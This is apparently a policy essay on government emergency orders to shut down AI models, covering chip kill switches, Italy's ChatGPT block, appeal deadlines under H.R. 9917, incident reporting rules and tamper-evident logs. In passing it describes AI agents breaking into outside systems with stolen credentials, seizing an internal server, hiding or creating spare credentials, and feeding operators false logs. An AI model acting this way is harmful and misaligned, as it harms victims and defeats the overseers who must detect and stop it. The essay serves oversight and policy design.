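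A government's ability to shut down a closed model depends on who controls the company that develops it. The US government can order an American developer to stop a model on servers anywhere in the world, but it has the same difficulty stopping a Chinese model hosted in China as Britain has stopping American ones.

Shutdown mechanisms built into chips might reach copies of an AI system that no developer controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that each advanced chip should run only with a valid licence, so that refusing to renew the licence would stop whatever the chip was running. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but need better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to the chips would have to agree to use it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes kill switches in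 chips, along with limits on the connections between chips. These mechanisms would do little about chips already in use that lack them, and a remote switch would be a target for attackers.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

There is little evidence on the harm a broad order does, and the best-known study is of an early case. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after changing its privacy notices and controls.

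The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the block's effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries, and compared the change in Italy after the block with the change elsewhere over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally, but it assumes that without the block, Italian output would have followed the same trend as output elsewhere.

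Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. The block covered 18 working days, so if output was normal for the other 16, the loss was about one day's work, or between 5 and 6 per cent of normal output over the block.

The economists also looked for signs that people were getting round the block. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a mix of other countries weighted to match Italy's earlier figures. Google searches and data on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, both showed a significant rise in the use of circumvention tools.

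Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the 50 per cent figure look less reliable as a general estimate. It used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and also measured code quality. After the block, less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better work, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks.

A four-week block in one country can show how quickly people adapt and how easily they get round a national restriction, but not how much disruption a worldwide shutdown would cause today. ChatGPT was four months old in March 2023, and few businesses had built essential operations on it. Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, was still available. Programmers are also better than most people at getting round a block, but a tool that disguises their location won't work if the developer has stopped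 the model everywhere. A worldwide order would therefore prevent more harm than a national one, but it would also cause users more disruption.

The first study suggests that much of the harm comes early, while people look for a substitute. If so, lifting a mistaken order after one day prevents less harm than it would if the harm were the same every day.

### An agent in one customer's account

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent runs on a hosted model that 300 hospitals also use to summarise patients' notes and check prescriptions. At 9 a.m. a bank reports that someone has logged in to its systems with stolen passwords. The developer traces the log-ins to the agent and finds that it tried to log in to 40 other companies' systems overnight, always through the delivery company's account.

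An official choosing a measure can start with the questions Feldgoise and colleagues suggest: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. Here the activity comes from one account that the developer can suspend, so the order should require the developer to do that, end the account's open sessions and cancel its scheduled tasks. The delivery company should switch off the program that runs the agent, because the program could otherwise send its requests to a different model.

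Throttling would let the break-ins continue, and stopping the model would disrupt 300 hospitals without doing more to stop this agent. Even after the right measure is taken, the victims have to change the stolen passwords and look for anything the agent left behind. The Center for Data Innovation points out that OpenAI had to revoke credentials and rebuild compromised systems after the Hugging Face attack.

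The order should state in advance how everyone will know whether it has worked. In this case the test could be one hour without a new log-in by the agent after the developer confirms the suspension. The order can also set out when to go further, provided the evidence supports the broader measure:

1. If the log-ins continue, the agent probably has access to another account. The developer looks for the same pattern in other accounts and suspends those too.
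2. If the agents of unrelated customers start doing the same thing, the fault is probably in the model. The developer cuts off all agents' access to outside systems. Hospitals keep their summaries and prescription checks if these can run without that access.
3. If that fails, the developer stops the model for everyone and moves the hospitals to a fallback.

If the developer doesn't confirm a step within 15 minutes, the official contacts the cloud company that hosts the model.

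Hospitals and other essential users need a fallback that is set up before an emergency. The simplest is an earlier version of the model, run on separate servers for a fixed list of these users and without access to outside systems. If the earlier version has the same fault, hospitals need a model from another company or a procedure that staff can follow without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to cancel operations. A hospital that has never practised working without its AI system could have to do the same if that system is shut down.

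Hospitals have to do some of the preparation for a shutdown themselves. Security executives quoted by ITPro advise organisations to list where they use AI models and which processes depend on them, and to avoid relying on a single provider. They expect smaller organisations to have the most trouble, because they can't afford several models. Some companies already ask AI vendors for shutdown clauses in their contracts, according to TechTarget, and a hospital could use the same contract to require a working fallback. Under H.R. 9917, the AI company would have to notify users only after receiving an order. For a broad order, an hour's warning to essential users would be worth the delay unless the harm was growing quickly.

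An exemption for hospitals also gives an attacker a reason to steal a hospital's account, so the developer should monitor exempt accounts more closely than others and be able to suspend them individually.

### When the narrow order fails

A narrow order that fails costs time, and the agent goes on doing harm while officials find out. Let q be the chance that the narrow order works, w the hours needed to find out, h the harm per hour, N the cost of the narrow order and B the cost of the broad one. Suppose the broad order always works. Starting with it costs B. Starting with the narrow order costs, on average,

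N + (1 − q)(hw + B),

because if the narrow order fails, the harm continues for w hours and the broad order is still necessary. Starting narrow is cheaper as long as

w < (qB − N)/((1 − q)h).

Suppose the broad order costs $50 million and suspending one account costs $100,000. This table gives the longest check that still makes the narrow order the better start:

| Harm per hour (invented) | Chance the narrow order works | Longest worthwhile check |
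|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 80% | About 40 hours |
| $5 million | 30% | About 4 hours |
| $50 million | 80% | About 4 hours |
| $50 million | 30% | About 26 minutes |

With the one-hour check in the example, the official should start with the account in every case except the last. Starting narrow is better under a wide range of conditions because there is so little to lose by trying it. The official should still move to the next measure as soon as the evidence shows that the first has failed, and the developer can prepare that measure in the meantime.

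The formula leaves out harms that are hard to price. If stopping the model could cause deaths in hospitals, those deaths belong in B and favour starting with a narrow order. If the agent is attacking hospital systems, the deaths it could cause belong in h and favour a broader order from the start.

### Drills

Officials would have to guess q and w in a first emergency, but drills can provide estimates. Testers could run a harmless agent on an ordinary account and have it imitate an attack on test computers. The duty official would then send a practice order through the real channel. The testers would record how long the company took to receive, verify, carry out and confirm the order, and whether the agent did anything afterwards.

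If suspending the account stopped the agent in 16 of 20 drills, the best estimate of q would be 80 per cent. With only 20 drills, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. At 56 per cent, the 40 hours in the table's first row would fall to less than 13 hours.

The Center for Data Innovation warns that hackers would want to take over a shutdown mechanism and that companies would need protection against forged orders. To check that an order is genuine, a company could call the official back on a number it already holds, which adds a few minutes. Drills should sometimes include a forged order to test whether staff reject it.

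Few organisations seem to be ready. ITPro cites a survey by Kiteworks, a security software company, in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had predicted. Worried companies are potential customers for Kiteworks, and the survey covered businesses that use AI, not only the developers a government would order to act.

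H.R. 9917, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require developers to maintain a shutdown capability but does not expressly require them to test it. The Secretary would have to verify that a shutdown worked, but only after a real order. The bill would also excuse a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could claim that excuse, and if it had never tested the switch, the 30 days would begin only when the switch failed. A better rule would require regular drills and excuse only defects that a company finds and reports during a drill.

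Drill results will probably be too optimistic, because a harmless test agent may not hide itself or create spare credentials as a dangerous one might. A company that knows the date can also have its best staff waiting, so some drills should be unannounced. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but the company designed that system knowing what had happened. A drill based on an attack the staff have not seen would be a harder test.

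Practising a full shutdown would cause the disruption that the practice is meant to limit, but a developer can practise on a small share of its servers. Hospitals can switch one ward at a time to the fallback they would use without AI, during a quiet shift with extra staff present. American hospitals already test their emergency generators every month and could test this fallback on the same schedule.

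## Keeping records of the order and its grounds

Testers time every step of a drill, but there might be no record of a real emergency unless the law requires one. In June 2026 the government did not publish its letter to Anthropic and gave its evidence orally, and the people involved still disagree about who said what.

### Two records

Anyone reviewing an order needs records from both the company and the government. The company's record covers what the system did, while the government's covers what officials knew, whom they consulted, and which narrower measures they rejected and why. The company's record might prove that an agent broke into a bank, but not that the official knew about it before signing the order. With only the government's record, the reviewer would have to trust the official's description of the danger.

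For the delivery company's invoice agent, the two records might look like this:

| Time | Company's record | Government's record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Bank reports log-ins with stolen passwords | |
| 09:20 | Staff trace the log-ins to one account and copy its logs | |
| 09:25 | Staff call the duty official | Duty official takes the call and notes the caller's name |
| 09:40 | | Model testers advise that the fault is probably in one account; one tester disagrees |
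| 09:50 | | Official rejects throttling (break-ins would continue) and stopping the model (300 hospitals use it) |
| 09:55 | Staff receive the order and call back to verify it | Official signs an order to suspend the account |
| 10:05 | Staff suspend the account, end its sessions and cancel its tasks | Official receives confirmation |
| 11:05 | Staff find no new log-ins | Official notes that the order worked and sets a time to review it |

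Each entry also needs its author's name and the time it was written, because a note about events at 09:40 deserves less trust if someone added it the next day. Both records should use one time zone, since 18 June in Washington can be 19 June in Canberra.

The company should record the exact version of the model, the agent's commands, the alerts that staff saw and any changes they made afterwards, because a repair can destroy evidence. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act forbids the provider of a high-risk system from altering it during an investigation in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes, unless the provider tells the authorities first.

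The government's reasons have to be specific. "Narrower measures considered and found inadequate" would fit any order, but a reviewer can test "throttling rejected because the agent needs only one successful log-in".

### Decisions not to act

Officials should also log each decision not to give an order, so that reviewers can check for missed dangers as well as overreach. Suppose an official receives 200 warnings in a year and gives 10 orders, 3 of them unjustified. Of the other 190 warnings, 6 concerned real dangers. A reviewer who sees only the orders will find the 3 unjustified ones but not the 6 missed dangers, and will conclude that the official acts too readily. Logging only orders also gives the official a reason to do nothing, because only an order leaves a record that critics can use.

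The entry can be short, recording only the warning, when it arrived, the reason for waiting and the time of the next review. A House committee used the FAA's December 2018 estimate of future 737 MAX crashes to show what the agency had known while the aircraft kept flying, though the estimate wasn't written for that purpose.

The loose definitions in H.R. 9917 might produce 100 trivial incident reports a day, and an office that received that many could not explain each decision separately. It could log the trivial reports in batches and have a second person check a random sample.

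### What H.R. 9917 would record

H.R. 9917, now before the U.S. Congress, would create parts of both records. The sponsor's draft of 13 July provides for six steps:

1. **Incident report.** The company reports a covered incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. **Preservation.** After an order, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry, meaning its operating data.
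3. **Notice.** The company tells operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them.
4. **Confirmation.** The company confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
5. **Audit.** The Secretary verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
6. **Report to Congress.** The Secretary describes the finding that prompted the order, each action ordered and the company concerned.

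The company must take the second, third and fourth steps "as soon as practicable". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the reports and forensic records are meant to ensure that "we actually learn from failures".

The preservation duty starts too late for that purpose. It applies only after an order, so the bill would not stop a company from deleting its logs between the incident and the order. If the Secretary gave no order, the company would never have to keep them. The draft also leaves "telemetry" undefined and sets no retention period. A better rule would start the duty when the company learns of the incident. Keeping a copy of the weights would then let the developer repair the model without destroying the version investigators need. Logs may contain users' private conversations, so the law should also restrict who can read them.

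The draft requires less of the government. The Secretary must check whether the company obeyed, but no one reviews the Secretary's own finding unless the company challenges the order. The report to Congress has no deadline and could arrive months after the order ended. It need not include the evidence, the advice of the two officials the Secretary must consult, or the narrower measures the Secretary rejected.

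The Secretary would have no duty to publish the order either. Users would hear about it from the company, but the company would not have to give them the Secretary's reasons. A journalist could request the reasons under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond but often take much longer.

The draft exempts nonpublic information that a company submits to the Secretary from that Act, and from state, local and tribal equivalents. The exemption does not cover the Secretary's own findings, though officials might black out any passage that repeats what the company told them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report about an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and companies may disclose more if their rivals cannot read it. Both reasons weaken with time, but the exemption has no end date. The following wording would close most of these gaps:

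> Within 24 hours of giving an order, the Secretary shall publish it with the facts on which it is based. Within seven days, the Secretary shall send Congress the evidence, the advice received and the reasons for rejecting each narrower measure. The Secretary may withhold a passage from publication only if it would reveal classified information or a flaw that the company has not yet fixed, and shall publish the passage once that reason no longer applies.

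### Reporting deadlines in California and Europe

Fifteen days is also the standard reporting period in California and the EU, but both have shorter deadlines for the worst incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law as enacted. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, does specify the number of days.

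| Rule | Standard deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 (bill) | 15 days | None |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice (most capable general-purpose models) | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

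OpenAI had recorded the Medicare portal breach by 12 August and told Services Australia on 10 September. A five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, and a 15-day limit by 27 August. Such deadlines would not have sped up the discovery, because they run only from when the company knows of the breach. To help detect incidents, companies that sign the Code must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

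The choice between a five-day and a 15-day reporting limit could also have mattered in July. OpenAI found on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal server. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a five-day limit would have required a report by 10 July, and a 15-day limit by 20 July, the day OpenAI stopped the tests. OpenAI dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July, the day after the first deadline, but Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July.

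The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it would probably not have required a report on either the Medicare breach or the Hugging Face attack.

A California report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the Code, companies must report much more, including the chain of events, their response and, when available, the root cause and any related near misses. They must also update the authorities at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep the documents for at least five years.

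California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* entry. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent. Article 73 goes further than either against inaction by requiring the national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

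Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require companies to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress also passed this bill, American companies might have to report the same incident to two departments. A single form that goes to both would save time.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is poor evidence if the company, or an agent inside its systems, can rewrite it unnoticed. H.R. 9917 has no rule about such tampering. In a tamper-evident log, software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the code of the entry before it. Changing an old entry therefore changes every code that follows.

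A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Each entry's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 10, adding the time written as a number, and dividing by 97. The first entry has no predecessor, so its calculation uses zero as the previous code.

| Entry | Calculation | Code (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 Agent enters an outside server | 0 × 10 + 905 = 905 | 32 |
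| 09:20 Monitor alerts the engineer on duty | 32 × 10 + 920 = 1,240 | 76 |
| 10:10 Engineer stops the agent | 76 × 10 + 1,010 = 1,770 | 24 |

The engineer took 50 minutes to respond. Suppose a manager later changes the time of the alert to 10:05, so that the response seems to have taken five minutes. The second code becomes 64 and the third becomes 1. Anyone who kept the original final code, 24, can tell that someone has altered the log.

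The manager could recalculate all the codes, so someone outside the company must hold a copy. If the company sends its latest code to a regulator every hour, it can secretly rewrite only what it has logged since the last delivery. The toy example has only 97 possible codes, so a forger could quickly find a false entry that produces the right one. A real hash covers the full text of each entry. The widely used SHA-256 method has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a match.

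The codes cannot prove that an entry is true or that the log is complete. If the monitoring software had recorded the alert at 10:05 in the first place, every code would have matched, and an event that nobody records leaves no gap in the chain. In the Brown University scenario, the agent feeds its operator false logs, which a tamper-evident system would preserve. A second log, such as a cloud company's record of network traffic, can expose false or missing entries if the agent cannot access it.

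### Lodging secret grounds with a court

Some grounds for an order must stay secret, at least for a while. The law can require the official to file them with a court when giving the order. The official sends the signed order to the company, and sends the court both the order and the full evidence through a secure channel. The clerk records the time and seals the file. Similarly, American surveillance law requires the Attorney General to inform a judge when authorising an emergency wiretap.

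The sealed file records the official's reasons before anyone challenges them. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, and a dated file makes those grounds easier to establish. The official can also give the company the file's hash. If a judge later opens the file to the company's lawyers, they can use the hash to check that nobody has replaced it.

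The company still needs a summary it can respond to. If the ground is a flaw in the model, officials have little reason to hide the details from the developer, who has to fix it. If the ground is an intelligence report that a foreign group has gained access, the summary could identify the accounts involved without revealing how the government found out. A lawyer with a security clearance could read the rest on the company's behalf.

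A judge who reads only the government's evidence may not notice what is missing from it. The surveillance court has this problem, and because its targets can rarely challenge an order later, its judges depend heavily on the accuracy of the government's files.

### The review of the FBI's surveillance files

Since 2001 the FBI has required its agents to keep a "Woods File" for surveillance applications, with a document to support every factual claim. The agent and a supervisor sign a form confirming that the file contains this support. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, tested 29 applications that his staff had selected from more than 700, and described the test in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020).

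The FBI could not find the files for 4 of the 29 applications, and for 3 of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or claims that their files did not adequately support, with an average of about 20 such problems per application. Horowitz did not judge whether any of these problems mattered.

The department then reviewed the applications itself and found only two material errors, neither of which invalidated the court's authorisation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers*. Lawfare notes that the department left the final judgement on that to the court. According to KSL's report *FBI*, the FBI counted roughly 200 minor errors, such as typos and wrong dates, among nearly 7,000 facts.

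The number of material errors later rose to four, in three applications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes each. In one, agents wrote that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke the police. The department reported 209 errors in total and maintained that none had undermined the court's decisions.

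About 3 per cent of all the facts were wrong and fewer than 1 in 1,000 were materially wrong, but about one in ten applications had a material error. The department was also assessing its own work, and some errors that it called immaterial look serious. One application gave the destination of a target's trip as a country that worried counterintelligence officials, but the destination in the file was a country on another continent. The sample was not random, so these rates may not hold for other applications.

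The files made it possible to find the errors, but too late to help the targets, because the surveillance had ended in every case. Earlier internal checks had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, but FBI headquarters had not studied the problems for patterns. FBI offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would examine, so they had time to collect missing documents. A reviewer of shutdown orders should choose files without warning and read them while the orders are still in force.

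Comparing claims with a file also cannot reveal evidence that the official left out. The government should therefore have to record the evidence against an order, such as tests showing that other models can do the same thing. The auditors found that some FBI agents had checked only the new claims when renewing surveillance, so an official who extends a shutdown should also recheck the claims behind the original order.

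Records are sometimes missing. The FBI found 183 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications, and Indian authorities have failed to keep records of their internet shutdowns. A shutdown law could make an order lapse if the official has not filed the record within a day.

### What officials must write before an order

Officials may object that paperwork takes time they do not have in an emergency. Most of the record can wait. Before giving the order, the official needs to write only one page:

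- the system, and the account or function to stop;
- the facts that meet the trigger, and the source of each;
- the measure required, and when it ends;
- the next narrower measure, and why it would not work;
- the official's name and signature, and the time.

Within 24 hours, the official adds the full evidence to the record, including any evidence against the order, along with the advice received, the other measures considered, the expected harm to users and a note of every call with the company. Reporting laws already let companies complete reports in stages. Article 73 lets a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later, and SB 53 allows amendments.

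If filling in the page takes ten minutes, the delay lets through about a third of 1 per cent of the harm from an attack that does harm at a constant rate for 48 hours. In an event as fast as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of runaway trading, it would let through 22 per cent, but an official could hardly have decided in time anyway. An official who lacks the information to fill in the page probably does not know enough to give the order, but one who is only unable to type can dictate it on a recorded line.

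A more serious risk is that the official will spend the next 24 hours finding better reasons for the order than the original ones. The first page, already sealed in the court's file, makes this easy to detect. The official should mark anything learned afterwards as new, because it can justify keeping the order in force but cannot show that the official had good grounds for giving it.

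## Appeal, outside review and expiry

Signed and dated reasons restrain an official only if someone outside the official's department can read them and cancel the order. This review can happen before or after the order takes effect. Requiring approval beforehand prevents the harm from bad orders but delays good ones. Review afterwards lets good orders take effect at once, but bad ones do harm until a reviewer cancels them.

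The harm a bad order does depends partly on whether the company can get a stay, which suspends the order during the challenge. Some stays are automatic. For example, a pilot who appeals an ordinary FAA suspension can keep flying until the appeal ends. An automatic stay would make no sense for an emergency AI order, because a company could restart a dangerous system just by filing an appeal. Where a stay is not automatic, American courts apply a test from *Nken v. Holder* (2009). They ask whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would hurt others, and what the public interest requires.

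A court can refuse a company a stay even when the company is likely to suffer irreparable harm. On 8 April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, although it accepted that the designation would probably do the company some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In a passage MeriTalk quotes, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

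### The appeal clock in H.R. 9917

The draft before the U.S. Congress sets three time limits:

1. The company has 48 hours after the order to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. Asking does not stay the order.
2. The Secretary has five days to answer. If no answer comes, the law treats the silence as a refusal.
3. The company has 60 days after the order to petition the D.C. Circuit.

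Treating silence as a refusal helps the company because the Secretary can't keep it out of court by never replying. But the Secretary, who gave the order, is also the first to review it, and can reject the company's evidence without a written response.

Under the wording of H.R. 9917, a company has 48 hours from the order to ask for reconsideration, even if it receives the order later. The Pentagon's determination against Anthropic was dated 3 March but reached the company on 19 March, according to a brief by Anthropic. Under that rule, the deadline would have passed two weeks before the document arrived. A shutdown order would normally arrive at once, since the company has to carry it out, but the findings behind it might not. The 48 hours should start when the company has received both.

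The draft does not require the company to ask the Secretary to reconsider before going to court, but the company may not be able to do both at once. In *TeleSTAR v. FCC* (1989), the D.C. Circuit held that a party cannot petition the court over an agency's decision while also asking the agency to reconsider it. A company that asks the Secretary first could therefore lose up to five days before going to court. The draft sets no deadline for the court to rule and does not mention a stay by the court, though the D.C. Circuit could probably grant one under its general powers.

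No provision ends an order after a set time. It lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or the court strikes it down.

### An 18-day outage under that clock

Suppose the government had issued the June order against Anthropic under H.R. 9917, even though the bill's trigger would not have covered it. The company takes the full 48 hours and the Secretary the full five days. The company then asks the D.C. Circuit for a stay, and the court takes 20 days, the same time that passed between Anthropic receiving the Pentagon determination and the ruling of 8 April.

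| Date in 2026 | Under H.R. 9917 (hypothetical) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Clock starts | Lutnick's letter arrives |
| 14 June, 5:21 p.m. | Last moment to ask the Secretary | Outage continues |
| 19 June | Secretary's answer due | Outage continues |
| 26 June | Company waits for the court | Some organisations regain Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Company waits for the court | Fable 5 returns |
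| 9 July | Court rules on a stay | |
| 11 August | Last day to petition the court | |

The first ruling by anyone outside the executive branch would have come eight days after the outage ended. If Anthropic had skipped the Secretary and gone to court on the first evening, the ruling would have come on 2 July, still a day after the outage ended. A full judgment would have taken much longer. Although the D.C. Circuit had promised to work quickly on the Pentagon designation, it upheld it on 25 September, more than six months after Anthropic received it.

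Courts can move faster than this. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case a week after hearing it, and a judge can suspend an order within hours. The D.C. Circuit may also have felt less urgency about the designation because Claude kept running for Anthropic's other customers. But H.R. 9917 leaves the timing entirely to the judges.

Once an order ends, the case may end too, because federal courts don't decide disputes that have become "moot", meaning no longer live. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, describes how this can happen in a case about export controls on files for 3D-printed guns. The court heard a request for an injunction on 14 May 2021, but before it ruled, the government argued that the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files.

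That argument does not always work. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Legion LegalTech might have kept its case over the June order alive in the same way. But a small company whose service has returned has little reason to pay lawyers for a ruling that would mostly help others. A shutdown law could let a court rule on an order after it has ended and make the government pay the challenger's legal costs if the order was unlawful.

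### What pilots get

American aviation law sets almost the same time limits as H.R. 9917 but uses a different reviewer. Under section 44709(e) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately by telling the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, that an emergency requires it. The certificate holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the board to review whether there is such an emergency. The board must answer within five days and stay the order if it finds none. It must also decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing, whereas the 60-day limit in H.R. 9917 applies only to the company.

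Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot, although several doctors had found him fit to fly. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* looked at the first 24 petitions. The board rejected six on procedural grounds, such as a missing copy of the order, and its chief judge, William Fowler, refused a stay in the other 18. He said it "would be hard to think of any" circumstances that could ever justify a stay.

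Fowler had little room to decide otherwise, because the rules required him to accept all the FAA's factual claims as true. An airline dispatcher named Baird had sent the FAA certified proof of her training, heard nothing for five months, and then received an emergency suspension. Fowler called the delay "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, since he had to assume that the FAA was right about her qualifications. In another case, the FAA revoked a pilot's certificate about 17 months after his last alleged violation. Fowler ruled that an "emergency" could mean something serious, even if it wasn't urgent.

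AVweb's count covers only the first few months, under narrower rules. According to eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2003), which includes later amendments, the judge can now consider evidence on whether immediate action is appropriate. The judge must still start by assuming that the FAA's allegations are true, and holds no hearing at this stage. A hearing on the facts follows within 30 days of the appeal. A wait of up to 30 days may be tolerable when the order grounds one person, but it is long for everyone who uses a large AI model.

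Moving the first review out of the Secretary's department would therefore not be enough. In June, a reviewer required to assume that Fable 5 gave attackers dangerous new help would have had to ignore Anthropic's evidence that other models could give the same help.

### Restraining orders that lapse

A temporary restraining order stops someone from acting until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable injury would otherwise follow. The order lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it for up to another 14 days for good cause, or for longer if the other side consents. The person under the order can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice.

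A restraining order ends unless whoever wants the restriction goes back to court, whereas an order under H.R. 9917 continues by default, so the company has to go back to court to end it.

With a 14-day limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June, five days before the public regained access to Fable 5, so expiry alone would have shortened the outage by less than a third. The limit would have had a greater effect from the first evening, because Lutnick would have known he had two weeks to prepare evidence for a judge. An emergency AI order should expire sooner than a restraining order, because a judge has at least considered the restraining order before it takes effect.

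### India's review committees

India has had a form of outside check on internet shutdowns since 2017. The Supreme Court of India (2020) set out the rules in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*. Normally only the top home-affairs official of the central government or a state can suspend telecoms. In unavoidable circumstances a lower-ranking official can do it, but the order lapses unless the top official confirms it within 24 hours. A review committee of three senior officials, all from the government concerned, must then meet within five working days to decide whether the order was lawful.

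India's 2017 rules on internet shutdowns set no maximum length. In August 2019 the government cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the shutdown. On 10 January 2020 the court held that officials cannot suspend the internet indefinitely, that they must publish every order, and that the committee must review each suspension within seven working days of the previous review. It also rejected the government's claim that it lacked the technology to block the internet selectively. The judges wrote that accepting this claim would give the government "a free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time. American officials could similarly try to justify shutting down an AI system for everyone because the company cannot sort its users by nationality.

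The ruling did less for people in Kashmir. The Leaflet notes that it came after five months without the internet and did not call the shutdown illegal. The court could not tell which orders were still in force, because the government had not produced all of them. High-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021.

Compliance afterwards was poor:

- **Review.** In a follow-up case in May 2020, petitioners told the Supreme Court of India that Jammu and Kashmir had not set up a review committee. The court responded by creating a special committee, again made up of officials.
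- **Time limit.** In November 2020 the central government limited each order to 15 days, but officials could issue another when it ended. In 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of seven months through a series of short orders.
- **Records.** A parliamentary committee reported in December 2021 that the central government kept no records of the shutdowns that states had ordered.
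- **Publication.** Maheshwari and Daka (2024), in *Curtains over Connectivity*, count 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024 and find that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. In January 2024 the Supreme Court had to tell the government to publish the special committee's review orders, Newslaundry (2024) reports.

Later challengers can still cite the ruling despite these failures. But an official who ignored most of these duties faced no penalty, and the order stayed in force even if it was unpublished or unreviewed. The only exception is the 24-hour confirmation rule, under which an unconfirmed order lapses automatically. AI shutdown orders could also lapse if they are not reviewed or published.

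### Emergencies that outlast their causes

As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, the US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires a president to give public notice of an emergency, which ends after a year by default. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can renew it each year without anyone's agreement.

Presidents routinely renew emergencies. About 40 were in force in January 2025, including one declared over Iran in 1979 (Little, 2025). *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, cites an earlier Brennan Center count of 25 that had lasted ten years or longer. Many of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and groups, and Congress may be content to let them continue. Their length alone does not prove abuse, but it shows that a one-year limit on emergency powers does little to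 restrain someone who can renew them.

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains why Congress has hardly ever ended an emergency. The 1976 Act let the two houses end one by a joint decision that the president could not veto, but the Supreme Court held such decisions unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each house if the president objects. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

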